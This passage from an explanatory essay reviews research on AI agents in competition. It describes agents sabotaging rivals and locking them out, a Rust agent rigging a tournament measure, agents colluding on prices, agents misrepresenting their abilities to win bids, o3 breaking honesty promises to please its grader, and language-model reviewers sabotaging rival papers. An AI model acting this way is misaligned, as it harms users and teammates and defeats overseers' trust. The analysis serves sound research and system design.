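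The prompt also presented the game as an evaluation out of 100 points. A model that took this to be a contest for rank had an ordinary reason to choose B, even if it did not want its peer to do badly. To distinguish envy from sabotage, the researchers would have had to remove both the evaluation and the standings. The models were also offered the harmful options from the start, as in the laboratory experiments where people saw a box for sabotage.

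The models also answered questionnaires about envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, called it "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may describe emotions they do not have, so the models' choices are better evidence than their answers.

### Three orders for one program

Agents can become rivals without any mention of winning. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine. Each had orders to convert a Python program on a fourth machine to another language, but their target languages differed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The program could not end up in three languages at once, so only one agent could succeed. In the terms of the theory, they were competing for a fixed prize that they could not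 share.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed the agents for four hours. Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging each other and protecting their own work. They locked rivals out of their accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

Some episodes ended by force, when one agent shut the others out. Others ended in withdrawal, when all but one agent gave up, or in a truce that all three accepted. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

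The 98% describes how the conflicts ended, not whether Mythos 5 used sabotage along the way. In some episodes, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict constructively. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly.

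Truces usually began when the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left apologies in notes and in the program's change log, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to hold a tournament that the best-performing programming language would win. The agent responsible for Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The tournament ended the sabotage, but it gave the agents a reason to manipulate the measure, and the losing agents' users had never agreed to a tournament.

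Anthropic does not report a version of the experiment in which the agents knew about each other from the start, or one in which their orders were compatible. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the sabotage came from conflicting goals and how much from the agents' ignorance of each other and their orders. Ignorance seems to have mattered, because many agents stopped once they understood the situation. The conflicting goals seem to have mattered too, because the Rust agent kept seeking an advantage after everyone's orders were known.

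Another of Anthropic's experiments shows that agents can lose much of their work without any rivalry. Groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together. In the largest groups, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but few of these became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts, mainly by working in their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Ruined work is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless the logs also show what the agent was trying to do.

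### A flooded queue and a price agreement

Anthropic also asked agents to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, or more than 20,000 requests for each one.

This is dissipation of the kind Tullock described, because extra requests could not create extra capacity. The number of requests does not show what share of the prize the agents used up, because Anthropic does not give the cost of a request or the value of a job. If each request cost an agent one hundred-thousandth of the value of a job, all the requests together would have cost as much as 24 jobs are worth, about a fifth of what the agents gained. If each request cost five times as much, the total would have slightly exceeded the gain. When effort costs very little,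 contestants can therefore generate enormous activity without losing much, though the owner of the system still has to handle the traffic.

Anthropic attributes the flood partly to the similarity of the agents. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one makes a bad decision, the others probably will too. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. But agents that differed from one another would also have had a reason to ask more often, as long as asking took little effort and nobody limited it, so similarity isn't needed to explain the queue.

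In the pricing experiment, rivalry would have been useful. Three to eight agents bought the same good at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In standard theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

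Without the private channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with the same costs should also end up at the same price if they compete fully. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far above the wholesale price the agents stayed, which Anthropic does not report.

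### Selection without any announced reward

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ruled out wording and role-play as explanations. Their agents had no indication that they were in a market, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their standing instructions. For 25 rounds, they answered arithmetic questions, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

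Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. Agents whose money ran out left the market. The researchers replaced each one with a new agent that received an altered copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version without money, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

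| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The pressure on agents came from the payments. With the fine, an agent had to answer at least 80% of questions correctly to avoid losing money on average. With the charge for tokens, it had to answer in 100 tokens or fewer. An agent that used 309 tokens every time lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Even at the end, the average agent in this market used too many tokens to break even.

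Agents in the token market got worse at arithmetic because working through a problem takes tokens. Their instructions gradually came to forbid such working, with phrases such as "no reasoning, no steps shown". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one of the original 20 agents. Altering the instructions cannot alone explain the decline, since accuracy rose in the neutral version, though not by a statistically significant amount.

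The experiment shows that competition can ruin a group's output even when no agent intends to win. It does not show that selection leads to sabotage, because the agents could not affect each other's work. The customer also used a plainly bad payment rule, paying for answers without checking them. In the market with fines, the same process more than doubled accuracy.

### Learning to win customers and audiences

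Pilgrim and colleagues also describe studies in which agents adapted to competition more directly. In one, *Evolving Deception* (2026) by Ying and colleagues, agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reviewing their results. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This is cheating rather than sabotage, but honest bidders still lost contracts, and customers chose suppliers based on false information.

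In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents, rather than just instructing them, to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents also behaved more harmfully. Competition may not have been necessary for this effect. Pilgrim and colleagues cite separate work in which optimising models for human approval made them flatter people at the expense of accuracy. Isolating the effect of competition would require comparing agents trained to beat a rival with agents trained to reach a fixed level of approval.

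Users can also create selection pressure when they copy what seems to work for others. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games in which each player gains by leaving the effort to others. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The researchers then simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the total payoff was low.

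In one of the games, a player who contributes one unit to a common fund gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Contributors therefore lose much more in the larger group, as they do under equal sharing in a large team. The result concerns free-riding, which needs no hostility between the agents. The selfishness came from the researchers' prompts, and imitation only determined how far it spread.

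### Language models in Tullock contests and all-pay auctions

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied agents that bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives capacity in proportion to it. When each unit of capacity is worth the same to an agent, this is Tullock's raffle with the prize divided instead of drawn by lot. With two agents and a prize of 100, each again bids 25 in equilibrium.

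The agents, which ran on Gemini Pro, reached this equilibrium when their prompt told them to maximise profit in the current round and ignore the future. People in similar experiments usually spend much more, but those experiments used different instructions and real money, so this is not a fair comparison between people and models.

Another prompt told the agents that they would play ten rounds and that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, they would receive the same shares at a lower cost. It also advised them to bid well below the equilibrium and to punish a rival who took advantage. In one game, the two agents soon lowered their bids to the equivalent of 5 and 10, and the lower bidder stayed at 5 to invite the other to match it. If both bid 5, they use up a tenth of the prize instead of half.

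This agreement was fragile. When the agents knew that the game had many rounds but received no advice, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. Larger groups could keep bids low only if they saw each agent's bid. If they saw just the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total was enough to calculate their profits. In a related game about how much to produce, an agent began to break the agreement in the ninth round and abandoned it in the last, when the other could no longer retaliate. The people who used a group chat in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment also stopped cooperating in the final round.

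Low bids do not save society anything in this game, because the bids are only a transfer to the network's operator.

As of spring 2026, nobody seems to have compared people and models directly in these contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen comparisons of language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Teo expects models to play closer to the textbook solution than people do, because models' training text includes the solutions to well-known games. The agents that maximised their profit in a single round fit this prediction. Those that followed advice to cooperate did not, but they had been instructed to depart from the equilibrium.

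Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including an all-pay auction. The study combines the results for this auction with those for two other auctions and a battle over several fields in one index. All the models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on it, so they competed in a similar way. But we cannot tell from this combined index whether the bids in the all-pay auction added up to more than the prize, or whether they were spread evenly between zero and the prize, as they should be in equilibrium with two bidders. Affonso takes human benchmarks from earlier research on other games, so the study does not fill the gap that Teo found.

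In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people competed directly with language models in a different type of contest. Each player submitted a plan for dividing 100 campaign trips between nine states, and the candidate with more trips to a state won it. More than 200 people took part, and their plans generally did better than the models', which tended to follow simpler patterns. The ten best plans in the first mixed tournament all came from people, but people greatly outnumbered models there, so a further tournament used equal numbers of plans from each. The contest tested how well players divide a fixed budget. It could not measure overspending, because unused trips had no value. Plans were due in early November 2025, so the results are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

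### Reward, wording and missing information

Yao's experiments show how much a prompt's wording can change agents' behaviour. With the same payoff formula, agents used up half of the prize under one prompt and moved towards a tenth under the other. The longer horizon explains some of this difference, but agents with a long horizon and no advice did not reliably lower their bids.

Wording probably also explains much of the hostility in the Hunger Game Debate. The competitive prompt introduced a single winner, an evaluator and the threat of removal together, and Ma and colleagues did not test their effects separately. A model trained on many stories about deadly competitions may write like a character in one. The fair judge reduced hostility considerably while the announced prize stayed the same, so the prize alone did not determine how the agents behaved.

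Models' own explanations are not much help in finding out why they compete too hard. After the four models had debated under the same rules, Ma and colleagues told each one that it had lost and asked why it had competed too hard. Grok 4 and o3 blamed the rules in almost nine cases out of ten, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 almost always blamed themselves.

An agent that deletes someone's files does the same harm even if it may only be playing a role, but the cause of its hostility affects the remedy. If the hostility comes from the prompt's wording, rewriting the prompt should reduce it with no drawback. If it comes from ignorance, as it seems to have in part of the conflict over the Python program, agents need a way to find out who else is at work and what their orders are. If it comes from the reward, it should return under any wording once the agents have learned that hostility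 is rewarded.

The best evidence that reward matters by itself comes from Pilgrim's markets, where agents that did not know the payment rule still changed in opposite directions under two different rules. However, those agents had no means of sabotage. The agents in Anthropic's experiment with the Python program had ample means, but the researchers did not vary the reward. Harbring and Irlenbusch measured how sabotage among people changes with the prize gap. None of these studies did the same with language-model agents, though such an experiment would be cheap.

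These results might not hold for long, because models differ greatly in how much they cooperate. In games where each player gains by being selfish, Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Anthropic tested only its own models in the conflict over the Python program, and Pilgrim and colleagues used just one model. A company that replaces its agents with a newer version, or mixes agents from several developers, cannot assume that they will reach a truce as reliably as Mythos 5 did.

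## Trials of credit assignment in training teams of AI agents

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The baseline is an estimate of what similar attempts usually earn. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and an advantage of 2 has twice the effect of an advantage of 1.

A baseline makes training steadier and does no harm as long as the agent cannot affect it. The probabilities of an agent's actions always add up to one, so adding the same amount to every advantage cannot make every action more likely, and the effects cancel out on average. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that, with such a baseline, an agent in a team also learns on average what it would learn from the joint result alone. But if an action lowers the agent's own baseline, the action's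 advantage rises even though the team gains nothing, and training makes the action more common. A damaged record could teach sabotage in this way. The safety of a credit-assignment method therefore depends on whether an agent can lower its baseline by weakening a teammate.

### Apples and StarCraft

Agents can learn to attack each other even when they aren't rewarded for outperforming each other. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, two agents gathered apples on a small map. An agent earned one point for each apple it took, and the apples grew back after a while. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earned no points and took time away from gathering. Each agent learned separately, by trial and error, from the apples it collected.

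When apples grew back quickly, the agents learned to gather side by side. As apples became scarcer, they attacked more often, because removing the rival left more apples for the attacker. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. In a second game, two wolves hunted prey, and every wolf near the catch was rewarded. Larger networks made these agents cooperate more, so in each game greater ability led to more of the behaviour the rewards favoured. The apple game fits the theory of shared output, since one agent's gain is mostly the other's loss when the total harvest is nearly fixed.

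The apple gatherers each kept their own harvest, so nobody had to divide a joint result. Jakob Foerster and colleagues addressed that problem in 2018 in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, which introduced a method called COMA. They trained small teams of StarCraft units to win battles. During training, a neural network called a critic received information about the whole battlefield and predicted the team's result for any combination of actions. COMA compares the prediction for a unit's chosen action with a baseline, which is the average prediction over all the actions the unit could have taken, weighted by how likely each was, while its teammates' actions stay the same. If a unit is equally likely to shoot or retreat, and the critic predicts a team score of 0.7 for shooting and 0.4 for retreating, the baseline is 0.55 and shooting earns an advantage of 0.15. The researchers found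 that COMA performed better than similar methods without this baseline.

COMA does not reward sabotage if the critic predicts well. Crippling a teammate lowers the predicted team score, while the baseline also counts the harmless actions the unit could have taken. COMA credits each action with the team's later result, not with the unit's later advantages. The harmful action therefore gets no credit for making the team depend on the unit, even if that dependence makes the unit look more valuable.

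### Scores relative to a group

COMA's baseline requires a list of every possible action, which is impossible when an action is a page of text. Training a critic for a language model is also expensive and often unstable. Many developers therefore use group-relative training, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*. The model attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is

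(reward − group mean) / group spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a right answer to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of four attempts is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If two are right, they get 1 each. If all four are right, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a successful attempt gets a larger advantage when the others fail. This would reward sabotage, but the attempts normally run on separate copies of the task and cannot affect each other, so the model has no way to learn it. Sabotage might be possible if the attempts shared a disk or a test server.

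A designer could also apply the formula to several agents in one shared episode, scoring each against its teammates. The results below are derived from the formula, not from experiments. With two agents, the mean lies halfway between their rewards, and the spread is half the difference. The better agent therefore gets +1 and the other −1, whether the lead is one module or ten. This is a tournament with a prize gap of 2. If the agents tie, both get zero. Agents on a common reward always tie, so they would learn nothing.

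With three or more agents, the size of a lead matters again, but the scores still add up to zero. If each agent's reward in the software example is its number of modules, B gains a lot by destroying two of A's modules.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules without sabotage | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Modules after B's sabotage | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 0.27 | 1.07 | −1.34 |

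If all three agents doubled their output, their scores would not change, because the mean and the spread would double too. Scoring teammates against each other therefore removes any reward for a larger joint result, so an agent gains only by outperforming the others.

Designers can avoid this by comparing what agent B did with what it did in other runs of the same task, or with what it could have done instead. Three recent methods for teams of language models, SHARP, CCPO and C3, each use one of these comparisons, so their trials do not test the derivation. The nearest evidence comes from two-player games such as Go, where developers deliberately use scores of +1 and −1 and the programs learn to beat their opponents. But in Go, winning is the only aim and there is no joint result to protect.

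### Removing one agent's part

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers carry them out with search tools. One model plays all the roles, with different instructions for each. After a run, every agent receives a weighted sum of three rewards:

- the joint result, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
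- a credit for the agent's own part
- a score for making valid tool calls

SHARP calculates a worker's credit by masking that worker's part of the record, leaving everything else in place, and subtracting the new result from the joint result. This is a difference reward, because it removes each worker only from the full team. Shapley values, which the S in SHARP refers to, also account for smaller groups. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Group-relative training then compares each agent's total with the same agent's totals in other runs.

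Masking a worker's contribution does not change what the other workers contributed, so the baseline includes any damage the masked worker did to them. Suppose the planner gives two workers the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and the planner can recognise a right answer. A worker earns a credit of 1 only when it is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 9% of runs. If it could stop the other worker from answering, its average credit would rise from 0.09 to 0.9, while the team's success rate would fall from 99% to 90%. The worker would gain overall if its reward gave its credit more than a ninth of the weight given to the joint result. Using one model for both workers does not remove this incentive, because training reinforces each message according to the score of the role that wrote it.

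The planner can also raise its own credit, and more easily, by sending the question to one worker instead of two, because that worker is then indispensable. The user may want to avoid duplicate work, but the team loses its backup.

In SHARP's own trials, workers had little chance to harm each other, since each one saw only its own subtask.

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, runs a task twice to measure how much one agent helped another. In the joint run, a Thinker writes reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. In a separate run, the Solver sees only the problem. The Thinker's credit is the joint result minus the Solver's result alone. A misleading message can spoil the joint result but cannot affect the separate run, so weakening the Solver only lowers the Thinker's credit. The Solver cannot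 harm the Thinker in return, because it writes last. The Solver's own score combines the joint result with its result alone, and the joint result counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

The separate run protects the Solver only within an episode. Over many episodes, a Solver might come to depend on the Thinker's hints and do worse alone, which would make the Thinker look more valuable. Training does not directly reward the Thinker for causing this, because its score covers only the current episode.

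The same paper tests SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. An automatic checker gives the team +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The ratings set each agent's share of a small amount of extra credit or blame, and the shares always add up to one. After a right answer, an agent would gain by overrating itself and underrating its teammate, much as Carpenter's students undercounted each other's envelopes. After a wrong answer, it would gain by doing the opposite, because the higher-rated agent takes more of the blame.

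The adjustment is less than a fifth of the main reward, but group-relative training can magnify it. When every attempt in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the ratings, and dividing by the spread of the rewards scales these differences up to the size that differences in the main reward would have. The paper warns that agents might exploit the ratings, but it does not report whether they did. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes in their training environments, and one kind of loophole involved self-evaluation.

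### Trying other messages from the same point

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent measures the value of having the agent at all, not the value of the particular message it sent. This error distorts comparisons between agents, but it does not change which message training favors, because it is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point.

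The C3 method returns to the point just before an agent sent a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. In the main trial, a Reasoner wrote two plans for each maths problem and an Actor wrote four solutions based on each plan. Suppose three of the four solutions are right under the first plan and one is right under the second. Each plan's advantage is its share of right solutions minus the other plan's share, so the first plan gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the second gets −0.5. Each solution's advantage is its own result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the average result of the other three solutions under the same plan. A right solution under the first plan therefore gets 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

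C3 discourages sabotage because a message that weakened a teammate would lead to worse results than the alternatives, which all start from the undamaged state. This works only if the record contains everything that affects the outcome, including memory, tool outputs and the choice of who acts next. If an agent's message changed a file on a server, and the training procedure did not restore the file before trying the alternatives, the damage would also lower their results, and with them the saboteur's baseline. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for systems with such hidden state.

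Chen and colleagues also measured how accurate the credit is. As a reference, they ranked the alternatives at each point by running each one 16 times. C3's rankings, based on four runs of each alternative, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29. Such low accuracy could weaken methods like COMA, whose protection against sabotage depends on the critic's predictions.

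Even C3 hardly separates good messages from bad ones in long chains of agents. When Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and ranked the first agent's messages in each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, so its messages may have been about equally good. Still, an early agent in a long chain could probably do subtle damage that its credit would not reliably reflect.

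### Dividing the blame for a failure

When a team fails and there is no success to credit, Yang and colleagues propose finding the first message that put the task off track and training the agent that wrote it to prefer a better one. A judge, such as an automatic test or another language model, checks whether the run still looked viable at its midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the error, and so on, so a run of 64 messages needs about six checks. Agents that later tried to repair the damage can still receive positive labels, whereas penalizing the whole team would discourage them too.

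The judge could blame the victim of sabotage. If B hides a fault in a library, the run may look sound until A's module fails, and the judge would then pick out A's message. B earns nothing from the failure, but B is not corrected either. Searching by halves also assumes that the run went off track only once, so it can miss the first error if someone repaired it temporarily and the run later failed again. Yang and colleagues have not tested their proposal in experiments.

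### What the trials measured

SHARP, CCPO and C3 mostly improved accuracy, but by very different amounts. In the table, all agents in a comparison team received the same joint score. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition maths problems.

| Method and test | Common reward | Separate credit |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP, average of four sets of search questions | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| CCPO, MATH500, average of four models | 66.3% | 67.9% |
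| CCPO, MATH500, different training procedure, average of three teams | 77.3% | 76.9% |
| C3, MATH500, messages of up to 512 tokens | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| C3, MATH500, messages of up to 2,048 tokens | 89.0% | 89.5% |

The SHARP paper reports an average gain of 14% over multi-agent methods, some of them weak. Its gain over the strongest one is 1.8 percentage points, or about 6%. On one set of questions, assigning credit only to the planner added 0.6 points, assigning it only to the workers added 1.0, and assigning it to both added 3.8.

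CCPO's results come from single training runs and vary widely on small tests. On one set of contest problems, separate credit raised accuracy by 15 points with one model and lowered it by 12.5 points with another.

C3's gain of 8.3 points with short messages is unlikely to be chance, because Chen and colleagues trained five teams with each method. But the gain almost disappeared when agents could write more, so much of it may have come from learning to finish within the length limit. With long messages, Chen and colleagues trained only one team per method, and the team trained on a common reward later broke down completely. The 89.0% in the table comes from before the breakdown.

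Some trials also checked for free-riding. When the researchers removed the Thinker's message after CCPO training, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Thinker had been contributing something. With SHARP, 13% of the calls to workers were useful, meaning that masking the worker turned a right answer into a wrong one. Another 4.4% were harmful, and about 83% made no difference.

None of these trials measured sabotage. The closest measure is the share of harmful calls, which fell from 5.5% to 4.4% with SHARP, but it includes honest mistakes. It also relies on the damaged record, so a worker that disabled its backup and then answered correctly would count as useful. The CCPO paper leaves unreliable and hostile teammates to future work. A rise in accuracy cannot show whether agents sabotaged one another, because better work can outweigh sabotage, as it does under fully proportional sharing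 in the two-agent model.

### Whether trained models follow their grader

Reward rules can shape a model through training that reinforces whatever earned a reward, as happened with the apple gatherers. A more capable model may also work out what its grader, the process that scores it, rewards and act accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is earning a reward through actions the designers did not intend. A reward-seeker may behave well for the wrong reason. For example, it may avoid cheating on a test because it expects the grader to detect it.

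A model that only repeats what training reinforced should sabotage its teammates mainly in situations like those where sabotage increased its reward during training. A reward-seeker might start as soon as it believed the grader ranked it against them, and stop whenever it expected the grader to catch it.

Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They used versions from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped the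 two preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognise a statement of the grader's wishes in the prompt as a test. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
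| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended far more on what it believed about the grader. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also increasingly followed, during training, what they believed the grader preferred in harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Their choices changed much less when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so training had not just made them more suggestible in general. A version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests was also more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

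Reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. The trend in o3 varied between tasks, and safety training might have weakened it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because following the grader scores well in many different environments. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, but this is a guess. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain why models differ.

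Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between what the grader rewards and what users or developers want, but did not test conflicts between the grader and a teammate. They found that some trained models break a promise when they believe that doing so earns a reward, but their results do not show that such a model would harm another agent for the same reason. Researchers could use the same method to test this by teaching one copy of a model that its grader ranks teammates and another that its grader scores only the joint result, then comparing how the two copies treat a teammate's work.

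## Rules for deployed agents that share a workspace

A company that rents AI agents usually cannot retrain them, but it can decide which agents can affect one another's work, how to score them and which rules to enforce. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from simulations published in 2025 and 2026.

### A conference whose reviewers are rivals

Academic conferences give researchers a motive and a means to sabotage each other, because reviewers also submit their own papers. The largest machine-learning conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers at a time, partly because AI tools make papers easier to write, and they have begun to restrict access. ICLR, for example, limits each author to 20 submissions for 2027 and counts only people with accepted papers at major conferences as qualified reviewers.

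*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) simulated 6,660 conferences with up to 10,000 agents each. In the standard version, 500 agents worked in five research areas for 20 rounds. Four reviewers from the same area scored each paper, and the conference accepted the 27% with the highest average scores. Reviewers could sabotage a paper by scoring it two levels too low, or collude by giving an ally's paper the top score. Each dishonest review had a 1% chance of being audited, and audited reviewers could not submit papers for two rounds. Without dishonesty, the simulation behaved much like a real conference, in that a second committee would have changed 27% of its decisions, compared with 23% in a real experiment.

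The agents were programs that chose whatever gave them the most accepted papers on average. When each could submit three papers per round, reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time, and the total value of the accepted papers was 1.5% lower than with honest reviewers. When the limit varied between one and five papers depending on an agent's past scores, reviewers sabotaged 61% of the time and value fell by 13.5%. Under this second rule, giving a rival a low score also reduces how many papers the rival can submit later.

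These figures are for agents that never make mistakes. When the researchers made the agents' choices slightly random, losses from sabotage were about 7% under fixed limits and 13% under score-based ones. Fixed limits were still better, but by a factor of two instead of nine. Their drawback is that they give the best and worst authors the same number of chances.

### Alliances and assignment

In a large field, most of the benefit of sabotaging one rival goes to other contestants, but an alliance captures more of it. Suppose a low score pushes a paper off the accepted list, and each of 80 rejected papers is equally likely to take its place. A reviewer with one paper among the 80 has a 1.25% chance of gaining. An alliance of five with one such paper each has a 6.25% chance, and the risk of an audit is the same. Sabotage is therefore five times as valuable to a reviewer who cares about the whole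 alliance.

Allies also inflate each other's scores. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the accepted list and sabotage changed 0.7%. But small alliances lowered the total value of accepted papers by 0.2%, because an ally's top score helps only papers that were already close to acceptance. Sabotage weakened the link between scores and quality more than collusion did.

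Random assignment protects a large conference against collusion because allies seldom review each other. If an author has m allies among the A − 1 other members of the pool and each paper has R reviewers, the expected number of allies among them is

E = Rm / (A − 1)

If 20 authors in a pool of 100 form an alliance, 58% of their papers would have at least one ally among their four reviewers, compared with fewer than 1% in a pool of 10,000. An ally's top score changes the decision for about 31% of the papers that receive one, so in the larger pool the alliance gets only an extra 0.24% of its papers accepted.

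Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, which removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π, the probability that at least one of the 19 succeeds is 1 − (1 − π)¹⁹, however large the pool is. With π at 10%, that is 86%, and collusion gets 43% of the alliance's papers accepted. With π at 30%, it gets 71% accepted. For nine in ten of the alliance's papers to have no ally as a reviewer, the conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of allies' bids. Since it doesn't know who the allies are, it would have to limit every reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper.

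Reviewers who choose their papers probably know more about them than randomly assigned reviewers do. Li and colleagues leave measuring this loss of expertise to future work. Random assignment also does little for small teams, because if agents A, B and C review each other's modules, every reviewer is a teammate regardless of the assignment.

Random assignment does not stop sabotage either, because a randomly chosen reviewer is still a rival. In pools of 1,000 where agents could have up to five allies, collusion alone did no measurable harm, but value fell by 6% when sabotage was also possible. Part of that loss probably comes from the random element in the agents' choices. Reviewers from another research area would have no reason to sabotage, because their papers compete for different places, but they would know even less about the subject.

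### Language models as reviewers

Li and colleagues also ran 90 smaller conferences in which language models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash) made the decisions. Each had 50 agents, and most included two alliances of five. Some alliance members had instructions to maximise the alliance's acceptances, and others only their own. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity for sabotage when submission limits were fixed.

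| Agents and members' goal | Alliance members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, alliance's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek, own acceptances | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, alliance's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen, own acceptances | 26% | 15% |
| Numerical agents, own acceptances | 14% | 17% |

Members sabotaged outsiders most when they had a reason to help their allies. But even members told to count only their own papers sabotaged outsiders far more than other reviewers did, while numerical agents with the same goal did not. Li and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to favour their own group. Some members may also have expected their allies to help them in return, since the instructions described a game with no fixed end. In either case, an organiser who divides agents into named teams may encourage sabotage between teams without changing any reward.

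The sabotage did not lower the total value of accepted work in the DeepSeek conferences. Under fixed limits, that value was 8% higher when sabotage was possible than when everyone was honest, probably because authors submitted more often. They chose to submit nothing in 7% of their decisions instead of 13%, and because the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, more submissions mean more accepted papers. The experiment shows that these models are willing to sabotage, but not that a conference run by them would suffer from it.

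### Limiting what agents can change

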